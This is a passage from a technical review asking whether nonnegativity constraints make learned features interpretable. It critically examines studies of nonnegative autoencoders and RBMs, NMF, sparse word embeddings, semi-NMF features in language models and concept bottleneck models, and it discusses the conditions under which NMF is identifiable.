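For small weights, the combined penalty is the old quadratic penalty at twice the strength, so it should shrink the leftover negative weights without removing them. Ayinde and Zurada report fewer and smaller negative weights than with the old penalty.

In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) trained a classifier, which predicts labels rather than reconstructing its input, on handwritten digits and news articles. They constrained its weights to be nonnegative and compared the resulting patterns with those of an unconstrained network, principal component analysis and NMF.

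### The cleanest comparison

Lemme and colleagues came closest to training the same network with and without nonnegativity. They trained an autoencoder with 100 hidden units on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and varied only $\alpha$.

They measured the sparseness of each hidden unit's weights with a formula that Patrik Hoyer had introduced in 2004:

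$$s(v)=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_i|v_i|\,/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

It gives 0 when all $n$ entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The vertical stroke $(1,0,1,0)$ scores 0.59. So does $(1,0,0,1)$, two pixels in opposite corners, because the formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are. A feature with high sparseness can therefore be either a recognisable stroke or scattered dots.

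With no decay, the mean squared error per pixel on test images was 0.0107 and the sparseness of the weights was 0.53. With $\alpha=0.1$, the error was 0.0149 and the sparseness 0.94. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 changed almost nothing further (0.0151 and 0.93). Forbidding negative weights made the patterns much sparser and raised the error by about 40%, far more than the variation between the ten training runs. The sparseness of the codes fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35.

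Lemme and colleagues describe the resulting patterns as covering only blob-like areas, which fall short of pen strokes. They also report lower test error than NMF (0.015 against 0.047), but that result deserves little weight.

NMF's error was 0.011 on the training images and 0.222 on a validation set. Its validation and test errors differed fivefold, although both sets contain the same kind of digit and NMF had seen neither. The procedure for finding codes had probably not converged, so we can infer little about NMF's dictionary from this gap.

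Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2012) went on to run larger tests in *Online learning and generalization of parts-based image representations by Non-Negative Sparse Autoencoders*. According to an online *Paper Summary* of that article, one test used synthetic images built from 18 known patterns, and the network used only 18 hidden units when given more. This is encouraging, but matching the number of patterns is weaker evidence than recovering the patterns themselves.

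### Faces on which NMF found no parts

Nguyen and colleagues described their machine most fully in a later article, *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (2017). On MNIST, both the ordinary and the nonnegative machine learned strokes and dots, but the nonnegative machine's were simpler. They also used 2,429 small, well-aligned faces, the same number and size as Lee and Seung. On these, the ordinary machine learned whole-face patterns, while the nonnegative machine and NMF both learned eyes, noses and mouths.

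The ORL collection is harder. It contains ten photographs of each of 40 people, with varying light, expressions and glasses. The nonnegative machine learned parts of faces from these photographs, but NMF did not. As Nguyen and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from near zero, the machine's patterns changed smoothly from whole faces to parts of faces.

However, Nguyen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ partly by inspecting the patterns, looking for a value that gave both a meaningful decomposition and a good reconstruction. This shows that the machine can produce parts at some setting, but not that someone who set $\alpha$ without looking at the patterns would get them. They also acknowledge that the constraint somewhat reduces the machine's ability to reconstruct the data, which agrees with Lemme and colleagues' result.

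### Better parts and lower error together

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, by contrast, report both clearer parts and better reconstruction. They compared four methods, using 196 hidden units for MNIST and 300 for the ORL faces, which they reduced to 46 by 56 pixels. They measured reconstruction error as half the squared difference between image and reconstruction, summed over pixels and averaged over test images.

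| Method | Negative weights | MNIST error | ORL error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | allowed | 7.50 | 8.64 |
| Autoencoder of Lemme and colleagues | forbidden | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| NMF | forbidden | 2.81 | 7.57 |
| Autoencoder of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | penalised | 1.88 | 5.49 |

The margin over NMF on digits is less certain than it looks from the table. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, their method and NMF had similar errors, and theirs was better in one case.

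A more serious problem with the comparison to the ordinary sparse autoencoder is that the two networks had different weight penalties. The ordinary network had the usual penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$, on all its weights, while Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalized only negative weights, at the same strength of 0.003. For any given set of weights, their penalty is therefore never larger than the ordinary network's. Because their network is less restricted, it would be expected to reconstruct better whether or not it learned parts. In Lemme and colleagues' comparison, which doesn't have this confound, the error went up.

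Hosseini-Asl and colleagues saw strokes and dots in the patterns their network learned from digits, and blurred digits or large pieces of digits in the ordinary network's patterns. They plotted histograms of Hoyer's sparseness for all 196 units and concluded that the constraint made both encoder and decoder weights sparser. Their comparison with NMF and with Lemme and colleagues' network is less consistent. They first call their own patterns more localised than either, but a few sentences later they call the other two more local, so much so that strokes are hard to recognise. If the second description is right, patterns can be too small to read, and sparseness beyond some point makes them less interpretable.

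On the faces, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found whole-face patterns in the ordinary autoencoder and mostly whole-face patterns in NMF and Lemme and colleagues' network. Their own network's patterns showed recognisable pieces, usually several together, such as an eye with a nose. So the soft penalty gave clearer face parts than the hard constraints. The researchers suggest that a hard constraint forces the patterns to become complex.

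Their own experiments make that explanation doubtful. When they raised $\alpha$ from 0.003 to 0.3, which brings the penalty closer to a hard constraint, the face parts became smaller and sparser. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same trend. Something else must separate the soft network from the hard ones. One of several candidates is the soft network's decoder, which has a free bias for every pixel. These biases could store an average face and leave the hidden units to add local detail. NMF has no such bias, so it must build the whole face from its patterns.

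The pictures of faces are also not quite comparable. The autoencoder's pictures show its encoder weights (the pixels each unit responds to), while NMF's show the dictionary. When an autoencoder has separate encoder and decoder weights, the two sets need not match. And the pictures come from networks with 100 hidden units, while the errors in the table come from networks with 300, as many as there were training faces.

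Hosseini-Asl and colleagues argue that parts help reconstruction because faces are hard to compose from holistic features. Eigenfaces are a counterexample because they are holistic, yet no linear dictionary of the same size fits the training faces with a lower squared error. The network with the clearest parts also had the lowest error on both collections, so this experiment does not show whether parts still appear when the error is high. Lemme and colleagues' sparser patterns did come with a higher error, but a digit reconstructed with an error of 0.015 per pixel is still legible.

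### Word lists

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on Reuters news articles from 1987. For each of the seven most distinct units, they published the 20 words with the largest weights to that unit. The unit for grain is convincing because its list includes "wheat", "crop", "corn", "maize", "barley", "rice" and "bushel". The unit for company acquisitions has "acquire", "merger" and "asset", but also "barrel", "explore" and "barley".

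The data preparation helped. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 12,317 words to the 200 that carried the most information about the articles' category labels. Since every remaining word was a good clue to a category, it is less surprising that words from the same category ended up together.

Nguyen and colleagues published similar lists from news in the first half of 1998 and judged them coherent. The list for the Asian economic crisis is coherent, but the one they label "Winter Olympics" begins with "Butler" and "Richard" and includes "inspector" alongside "Nagano" and "Olympic". Richard Butler was the United Nations' chief weapons inspector in Iraq, so the unit seems to respond to two news stories from the same months, and the label covers only one of them.

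### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

Several of these groups also tested whether features that represent parts help with classification. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues stacked two autoencoders for the image collections and used one for Reuters. They trained a classifier on the last hidden layer, then fine-tuned the whole network with labels. NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories. A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild an image from a copy with missing pixels, and a dropout autoencoder trains with hidden units switched off at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

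| Pre-training | MNIST | NORB | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | 84.8 → 97.9 | 75.5 → 87.8 | 57.2 → 81.2 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 52.8 → 97.3 | 20.0 → 87.3 | 39.0 → 78.6 |
| Lemme and colleagues | 69.7 → 97.2 | 19.9 → 79.0 | – |
| Denoising autoencoder | 11.3 → 97.1 | 44.0 → 88.1 | 39.0 → 76.4 |
| Dropout autoencoder (half the hidden units) | 16.8 → 96.7 | 49.5 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 72.1 |

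The large differences all appear before fine-tuning, and some of those figures look like failed training. Guessing would achieve the same 20% accuracy on five equally common categories and the same accuracy of roughly 11% on ten digits. Three networks scored exactly 39.0% on Reuters, as they would if each always chose the same category. After fine-tuning, the advantage over the ordinary autoencoder on MNIST is 0.6 points, and on NORB there is no significant difference from the denoising and dropout networks. Fine-tuning constrained only the classifier's weights, so some first-layer weights became negative again.

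Ayinde and Zurada repeated much of this with a nearly identical network for MNIST. Their ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 73.5% before fine-tuning, rather than 52.8%, and 97.7% after it, slightly ahead of both penalised networks at 97.4%. They call the loss of accuracy minute, which seems fair. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues likewise report that Chorowski and Zurada's classifier became more transparent but predicted slightly less well. Nguyen and colleagues trained a standard classifier on their hidden units, and its MNIST error rates were 1.40% with the constraint, 1.38% without it and 3.25% for NMF.

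Ayinde and Zurada also traced a single decision through a tiny network that distinguishes the digits 1, 2 and 6. They kept it small because a larger network might have been harder to interpret. When the network was shown a 2, two of the ten units in the first layer responded most, each to a different piece of the digit. Those two had strong connections to four units in the second layer, which favoured the output "2", and the network gave that answer a probability of 99.6%. Because most of the weights are positive, a reader can follow the strong connections without checking for cancellations.

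### What the evidence rests on

The images in these experiments are small. The largest, the ORL faces that Nguyen and colleagues used, measure 92 by 112 pixels. Digits are also close to being sums of strokes. The researchers judged the hidden units by eye or by sparseness, without independent human judges.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their hidden units in a way that doesn't rely on visual judgment. They used the units to select risk factors for readmission among 1,405 heart-failure patients, and repeated the selection on ten resampled versions of the data. The nonnegative machine's selections were much more consistent than those of the ordinary machine or a sparse linear model on its own, and roughly as consistent as NMF's once the selections were large. Consistency doesn't prove that the features are meaningful, but features that changed with every resampling would be hard to trust.

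Recent work uses the same methods and often the same kind of evidence. *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* reports that nonnegative weights silence many hidden units, much as Lemme and Nguyen had found, and that an otherwise identical network without the constraint was slightly more accurate. *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) stacks several factorisations of radar images and supports its claim of interpretability by showing each layer's patterns, which become more abstract with depth. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) states that nonnegativity "ensures that the resulting components are physically interpretable", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

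Stacking layers can leave the intermediate patterns ambiguous, which pictures of them cannot reveal. *Supervised Deep Multimodal Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Brain Network Analysis* (2026) describes groups of brain regions with a product of several nonnegative matrices, one per layer. If every group has at least one region that belongs to no other group, the data determine the product, except for the order and scale of its columns, but not the individual layers. Different sets of intermediate patterns can therefore fit the same data equally well.

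## Do people and automatic tests find nonnegative features clearer?

Some tests give a judge a task that is easy only if a feature has a clear meaning, then count the successes. This is more demanding than looking at a network's patterns. The results mostly favour nonnegative codes, but most of the comparisons also changed other things, such as the number of features or their sparsity, so working out what nonnegativity contributed takes some care.

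### The word that doesn't belong

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the contexts in which the word appears. In a word-intrusion test, a judge sees several words with high values on the same entry of their vectors, plus one word with a low value there, and has to pick out the low-value word. This is easy if the high-value words share a theme. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and a guess among six words is right one time in six.

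Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, used crowd-sourced judgements of this kind to compare two ways of compressing word statistics from a large collection of web pages. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), which is equivalent to principal component analysis when the data are centred. The other was their own method, which solves

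$$\min_{A,\,D}\ \sum_i\Bigl(\lVert x_i-a_iD\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\ge 0,$$

where $x_i$ holds the statistics for word $i$, $a_i$ is its code and $D$ is the dictionary. The term with $\lambda$ penalises the sum of the activations. A cap on the length of each dictionary pattern keeps the penalty effective. The dictionary may have either sign, so this is semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty.

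They chose the constraint for psychological reasons. People asked to describe a concrete thing typically list 10 to 20 properties, and remembering negative facts, such as that dogs don't have wheels, would be wasteful.

Murphy and colleagues report a very clear advantage in interpretability for the nonnegative vectors. One of their examples shows why SVD is hard to read. Its vector for "pear" is good, since the nearest neighbours are "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon". But the entry where "pear" has its largest weight has "action", "records" and "government" at its positive end and "sound", "need" and "species" at its negative end. A reader would have to find a theme for each end and then explain why the two are opposites, whereas a nonnegative entry has only one end to interpret.

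The two methods differ in sparsity and length as well as sign, though. The SVD vectors have small values on nearly every entry, while the nonnegative vectors have about 50 active entries per word. Murphy and colleagues tested both against human judgements of word meaning, with tasks such as grouping nouns into categories and answering synonym questions from an English exam. SVD did best with 200 to 300 entries and the more readable nonnegative vectors needed at least 1,000, but their best results were similar.

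It is impossible to tell whether the judges benefited from nonnegativity or from sparsity, because the sparsity penalty and the nonnegativity constraint both produce zeros. Zeros make the intruder easier to spot, because it can be entirely absent from an entry instead of merely low on it.

The test also gives only weak evidence that someone could predict when a feature is active. With 1,000 features, 35,560 words and 50 active features per word, the average feature is active on about 1,800 words. The judge sees only the few words on which it is most active, and a clear theme among those is little evidence that the rest share it.

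### Groups of neurons in a language model

NMF has also been popular for explaining images. Shafran and colleagues cite several methods that used it to isolate recognisable parts such as eyes and noses, including CRAFT, a 2023 method by Thomas Fel and co-authors. Shafran and colleagues' own study is the most thorough recent test of a nonnegative code on language models.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units people usually call neurons. For each token, the MLP computes an activation $a_i$ for every neuron and outputs

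$$\sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed pattern that neuron $i$ contributes to the model's running representation of the token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Shafran and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that are active together.

They put the activations for many tokens into a matrix $A$, one column per token, and approximated it as $A\approx ZY$ with $Y\ge 0$. Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons whose weights may be positive or negative. Each row of $Y$ records how strongly one feature contributes to each token. Features are simple to label because the largest entries in a feature's row show which tokens it helped to reconstruct.

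The fitting procedure alternates between the two matrices. With $Y$ fixed, finding $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares problem. With $Z$ fixed, every entry of $Y$ is multiplied by the matching entry of

$$\sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]_+ + [Z^{\top}Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^{\top}A]_- + [Z^{\top}Z]_+\,Y}},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. Splitting the matrices by sign keeps the multipliers nonnegative, as they are in Lee and Seung's updates. At each step the procedure also sets all but the largest 1% of the weights in each feature to zero (5% in GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons). So this study imposes sparsity on the dictionary, whereas Murphy and colleagues imposed it on the code.

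Shafran and colleagues used only 200 training sentences, ten on each of 20 concepts, all written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. The factorisation extracted between 100 and 400 features from these sentences for each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

#### Can a label predict the feature?

For the concept-detection test, GPT-4o-mini described what a feature's top tokens had in common. The researchers then generated five new sentences that fit the description and five that had nothing to do with it. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, ignoring their lengths.) The score is

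$$\log\frac{\text{average for the fitting sentences}}{\text{average for the neutral sentences}}.$$

If the averages were 0.3 and 0.1, the score would be $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the label predicts nothing.

This test is closer than word intrusion to the definition of interpretability used here, because it checks a label on new text. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the score uses the natural logarithm, these averages correspond to ratios of roughly 20, 2.2 and 1.6. In the last layer, the standard deviation across features was 0.62, larger than the average, so the labels there were not very informative.

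This test compares new sentences with the columns of $Z$ without computing nonnegative codes for them. It therefore measures whether the dictionary points in meaningful directions, but not whether someone could read a new sentence's code and trust that it lists the right features.

#### Can the feature change what the model writes?

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues had each model continue the phrase "I think that" while they amplified one feature. They generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs, for a total of 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature's label and on fluency, using a separate rating for each. They combined the two ratings using the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, and used the score from each feature's best combination of strength and sign.

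The semi-NMF features' average combined score in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23. These scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2, but the other unsupervised methods scored lower. The semi-NMF features beat sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a chosen concept.

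Two details weaken the link between these scores and readability. For every method, the labels in the later layers came from the words that a feature made most and least likely, so steering there partly checks that a feature which promotes certain words does promote them. The researchers also tried negative amounts of each feature, because some features suppress a concept, but a nonnegative code never contains negative amounts.

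People played only a small part in the study. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, labelled the features and rated the steered text, so the whole evaluation depends on one model's interpretation of each concept. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which suggests the ratings are reliable, but the comparison didn't include the labels.

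#### A comparison between two nonnegative codes

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two kinds of sparse autoencoder, one of which was publicly available and trained on MLP outputs. In the detection test, semi-NMF features did about as well as the public autoencoders' features, or better. But the public autoencoders differed from semi-NMF in training data, size, the activations they modeled and the source of their labels.

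For a closer comparison, the researchers trained their own autoencoders on the same MLP activations from the same 200 sentences, with 100 features each. These did worse than semi-NMF in both tests. But weak sparsity penalties left features active on too many inputs, while strong ones left many features that were never active. The researchers trained 252 autoencoders and evaluated 2,520 saved versions to find usable ones, and they say the small dataset made training unstable. So this comparison shows that semi-NMF works better with very little data, but it doesn't establish that its features would be clearer if both methods had plenty.

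Sparse autoencoders, like semi-NMF, normally have a nonnegative code and a signed dictionary, so nonnegativity can't explain why semi-NMF beat them. The more likely reasons are that semi-NMF builds its features from small groups of existing neurons and doesn't need to train an encoder. The study didn't run the same factorisation without the constraint on $Y$, which would have tested the effect of nonnegativity.

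The study varied sparsity while keeping the sign constraint fixed. Keeping 10% of the neurons in each feature instead of 1% lowered the steering score in all five layers tested, for example from 0.45 to 0.34 in layer 23. Shafran and colleagues conclude that 1% is also the best setting for detection, but their detection scores were higher at 10% in four of six layers. All these differences are smaller than the spread in scores between features. Sparser features may therefore steer slightly better, but they were not consistently easier to label.

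They left out signed methods such as principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA) because earlier work had found them weaker than sparse autoencoders. ICA looks for statistically independent signals, which may take either sign. The earlier finding about ICA may not hold. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han blame ICA's poor reputation on implementations ill-suited to neural activations. If their result stands, a code can match sparse autoencoders on such tests without being nonnegative.

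#### What the days of the week share

In a follow-up experiment on features for the seven weekdays, Shafran and colleagues found a core group of neurons that all seven features used, along with neurons exclusive to each day. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 units. Amplifying Sunday's exclusive neurons raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 units and lowered the scores for the other six days. The separation wasn't perfect, since amplifying Thursday's exclusive neurons also slightly raised the score for "Wednesday".

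This is an appealing example of parts within parts, but the parts are additive only in a weak sense, because the Sunday neurons work partly by suppressing the other days.

The researchers looked for the same structure more widely by factorising the features again into fewer, broader "parent" features. In Llama, about 46% of the words that a parent's children promoted most strongly were also among the parent's top 50, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the method. That conclusion seems too strong, because the procedure chooses parents that can reconstruct their children, which should produce a good deal of overlap anyway.

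### Removing the negative values from named concepts

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from a different kind of network, the concept bottleneck model. This is a classifier whose hidden units are named in advance, such as "leopard" or "construction site", and whose predictions must go through those units. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. One added layer turns an image into a list of concept activations, and another does the same for text. The network then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the largest products, usually five, to score how well the text describes the image.

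The researchers set all negative activations to zero before this multiplication. One reason is that a negative value is hard to interpret, since it might mean that the concept is absent or that the image shows its opposite. Another is that two negative values have a positive product. Suppose an image has activations of 3 for "stripes" and $-2$ for "wheels", and a text has 1 and $-2$. The products are 3 and 4, so "wheels", which neither has, contributes more to the match than "stripes", which both have. With the negatives set to zero, only "stripes" contributes.

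Shi and colleagues compared this ReLU step with applying a sigmoid, squaring the activations, and leaving them unchanged. They measured sparsity by scaling each list of activations to Euclidean length 1 and summing the absolute values. A list with $m$ equally active concepts and zeros elsewhere has a sum of $\sqrt m$, so the square of the sum is roughly the number of active concepts. The table shows both the sum and its square.

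| Function | Nonnegative? | Sum for images | Roughly how many concepts | Sum for text | Roughly how many concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 63.0 | 3,970 | 60.7 | 3,680 |
| Square | yes | 58.8 | 3,460 | 23.5 | 550 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 11.7 | 140 | 11.7 | 140 |
| ReLU | yes | 2.7 | 7 | 5.7 | 32 |

The ReLU version describes an image with about seven concepts, few enough for a person to take in. Nonnegativity alone doesn't explain this, although Shi and colleagues present it as a benefit of the nonnegative space, because three of the four versions are nonnegative and they differ widely. Squaring leaves the image codes almost as crowded as they are with no restriction. It also turns the $-2$ for "wheels" into 4, so a missing concept looks like a present one. Of the four versions, only the ReLU turns a whole range of values into exact zeros, as the constraint does in NMF.

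The ablation therefore supports the narrow claim that cutting off negative activations makes a code much shorter. The researchers say this did not lower accuracy. They also found that the best-matching text scored higher with the ReLU (0.271, against 0.002 with no restriction), which they interpret as greater confidence. Neither measure tests whether people understand the code.

A study with people compared the finished model with SpLiCE, an earlier method for describing CLIP's representations with concepts. Participants saw the top five concepts from each method for 100 ImageNet photographs. They found the finished model's concepts more relevant in 55% of cases when it was trained on a general collection of captioned images, and in 65% when it was trained on ImageNet. Both versions of the model used the ReLU, so the study did not test the effect of the sign constraint.

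A unit with a readable name may not represent what the name describes. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect 60 concepts from a version trained on photographs of birds. The named concept matched 67% of the images that activated its unit most strongly, compared with 31% of randomly chosen images. In another example, the network labelled a photograph "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no such sign.

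### What readability costs

The explanation was still accurate in that the sign did drive the network's prediction. Shi and colleagues tested this more generally by deleting concepts. With only the top three concepts for each prediction, the ImageNet model kept an accuracy of 79.2%, close to its normal 81.7%, while three random contributing concepts gave 54.9%. Deleting the top three cut accuracy to 12.9%. These results are partly by design, since the network adds up only the five largest products.

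The concept model was less accurate than the original CLIP. A simple classifier on CLIP's own representations reached 83.9% on ImageNet, about two points higher than with the named concepts. On bird species that neither model had trained on, CLIP scored 62.3% and the concept model 36.3%. The researchers suspect that the concept model's general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts lacks many of the details that distinguish one bird from another.

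Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, raise a similar objection to sparse codes in language models. They consider transcoders, networks that learn to imitate an MLP with a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active. If $K$ units are active, the output is a nonnegative combination of only $K$ fixed patterns,

$$y\approx\sum_h z_h d_h,$$

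and that is often too little to reproduce what the original layer computes. Their alternative chooses a few matrices instead of a few patterns:

$$y\approx\sum_n a_n\,W_n^{\top}z.$$

The coefficients $a_n$ are sparse, but the hidden activations $z$ can be dense and don't have to be nonnegative. Each matrix can therefore respond to the details of the input, whereas a fixed pattern can only become stronger or weaker.

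In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, this design imitated the original layers more accurately than transcoders at the same sparsity. It was also competitive on 34 tests of whether individual units track a known property of the text or can steer the output. So units can be readable without the loss of fidelity. The result doesn't count against nonnegative features as such, because the units that Oldfield and colleagues interpret are the coefficients $a_n$, which come from the same kind of sparse activation function as a transcoder's hidden units. They removed the constraint only from the part of the layer that doesn't need to be interpreted.

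The case for nonnegative features in large models remains fairly open. In their survey, Barez and colleagues consider semi-NMF competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations but say systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Two of the three researchers behind the semi-NMF study also co-wrote the survey, so this caution comes partly from the people with most reason to promote the method. The semi-NMF study benchmarked at most 400 features and left testing with thousands to future work.

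## When does nonnegativity give the wrong parts, or no parts at all?

Even with nonnegativity, several dictionaries can reconstruct the same data perfectly, and some of them contain wholes instead of parts. This can happen with just two images of two pixels each.

Let the images be $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. A dictionary of single pixels, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, rebuilds them exactly with the codes $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. So does a dictionary of the two images themselves, with the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both solutions are nonnegative and have zero error, so the NMF objective does not favor the single-pixel parts over the whole images.

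### The gap between two cones

Plot each image as a point, with the first pixel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The images that a two-pattern dictionary can build fill the wedge between two rays, one through each pattern. Mathematicians call such a wedge a cone, in any number of dimensions. There are three cones here, each inside the next:

| Cone | Lower edge | Upper edge |
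|---|---|---|
| The two images | slope 1/2, through $(2,1)$ | slope 2, through $(1,2)$ |
| The dictionary | any slope from 0 to 1/2 | any slope from 2 to vertical |
| Everything nonnegative | slope 0, through $(1,0)$ | vertical, through $(0,1)$ |

The dictionary's cone must contain the images because the codes are nonnegative, and it must stay inside the quadrant because the patterns are nonnegative. When there is space between the images and the edges of the quadrant, infinitely many dictionaries meet both conditions. For example, the patterns $(1+\delta,\,\delta)$ and $(\delta,\,1+\delta)$ work for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. At $\delta=0$ each pattern is a single pixel, at $\delta=1$ each is a whole image, and at $\delta=1/3$ each is mostly one pixel with a faint trace of the other.

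If we add the images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the data, the innermost cone fills the quadrant and the gap closes. The single pixels are then the only possible dictionary, up to order and scale. The dictionary is now identifiable because each part appears once on its own.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives an exact test for dictionaries of two patterns. Each pattern must have a pixel that the other lacks and an image in which it alone is active. The strokes in the earlier four-pixel collection pass. When the only images are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the single pixels fail because both are active in both images, and the whole images fail because they share all their pixels.

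For larger dictionaries this test is no longer sufficient, but part of it remains necessary: no pattern may cover all the pixels of another. Suppose $w_1$ covers every pixel of $w_2$. Then for a small enough $\varepsilon>0$,

$$h_1w_1+h_2w_2=h_1(w_1-\varepsilon w_2)+(h_2+\varepsilon h_1)\,w_2,$$

and the right-hand side uses a different nonnegative dictionary to build the same image. So a dictionary with one pattern for a head and another for the nose inside it is never identifiable, even if both are real parts.

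### A figure with four limbs

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), Donoho and Stodden showed geometrically that many dictionaries fit the images if every pixel has some brightness in every image and there are as many patterns as pixels. They then described a kind of image collection that only one dictionary should fit.

Donoho and Stodden proved that a collection of images determines the patterns that make it up if it meets three conditions. Each image must be a sum of $P$ parts, each in one of $A$ positions, which gives $A\times P$ patterns. Each part in each position must have a pixel that nothing else lights up. The collection must include all $A^P$ combinations.

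They tested this on 256 images of a stick figure they called Swimmer. The figure has a 12-pixel torso and four six-pixel limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint "ghosts" of the torso appeared in several of the limb patterns.

The rules do not hold for the torso because it is in every image. Every image also shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so all four left-arm patterns can include a copy of the torso and every reconstruction stays exact. Half-strength copies in the left-arm and right-leg patterns would also work. Anything that all the images share can end up attached to some part in this way.

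The theorem also has an exception that Donoho and Stodden don't mention. With two limbs in two positions each, the rules call for four patterns, but the complete collection has only four images, so the whole images form a nonnegative dictionary with zero error. The proof goes wrong where it averages all the images that show one limb in one position. It treats the other limbs as absent from the average, although they are still there, spread faintly over their positions. Swimmer has far more images than patterns, so its dictionary can't hold every whole image, and the experiment is still good evidence that NMF can find the limbs.

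### Conditions that don't need every combination

Most collections of real images don't contain every combination of their parts. A more general condition is separability. The codes are separable if every part appears alone in at least one image. In symbols, for each pattern $j$ there is an image $n$ with

$$h_{jn}>0\quad\text{and}\quad h_{ln}=0\ \text{ for every } l\ne j.$$

The dictionary is separable if each pattern includes a pixel that no other pattern includes. When both factors are separable, the factorisation is identifiable. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces separability to hyperspectral imaging, which records a whole spectrum at each point on the ground. Researchers in that field call it the pure-pixel assumption, because each material must have a pixel that shows only that material.

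Gillis and Rajkó consider separability of both factors too strong for most data. A weaker requirement is the sufficiently scattered condition, which is easiest to picture with three patterns. Scale every code so that its entries sum to 1. The codes then lie in a triangle whose corners stand for images with a single part. Separability requires a code at each corner. Sufficient scattering requires only that the codes surround the circle that touches all three sides. For $k$ patterns, this becomes

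$$\Bigl\{z\ge 0:\ \sum_j z_j\ge\sqrt{k-1}\,\lVert z\rVert\Bigr\}\subseteq\{Hy:\ y\ge 0\},$$

where the left side is a round cone, like an ice-cream cone, and the right side is the cone of the codes. A further clause excludes borderline cases in which a rotated set of axes would enclose the codes too. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits Huang and co-workers with the main result, which is that NMF is identifiable if the codes and the dictionary both meet the condition.

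Suppose, for example, that every image contains exactly two of three parts, one three times as strong as the other, and that all six arrangements occur. No part ever appears alone, but the codes still surround the circle. Give the dictionary the same structure, with six pixels that each belong to two patterns, with weights 1 and 3. The dictionary is then identifiable. (If the two parts always had equal strength, there would be only three different images, and these could serve as the dictionary instead.)

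In this example, every pixel has a value of at least 1. Donoho and Stodden concluded that the factorization can be unique only if the data contain some zeros, but that holds only when there are as many patterns as pixels.

Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dictionary. The theorems also assume exact reconstruction. People rarely know whether their data meet the conditions.

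Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, argue that NMF is interpretable largely because it is identifiable. They reason that if the data are sums of parts, the unique dictionary must be the true one. That is right, but a unique dictionary need not consist of what a person would call parts. For example, when the two strokes always appeared together at equal strength, the only single pattern that fitted was the whole L.

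### Parts on one set of faces, wholes on another

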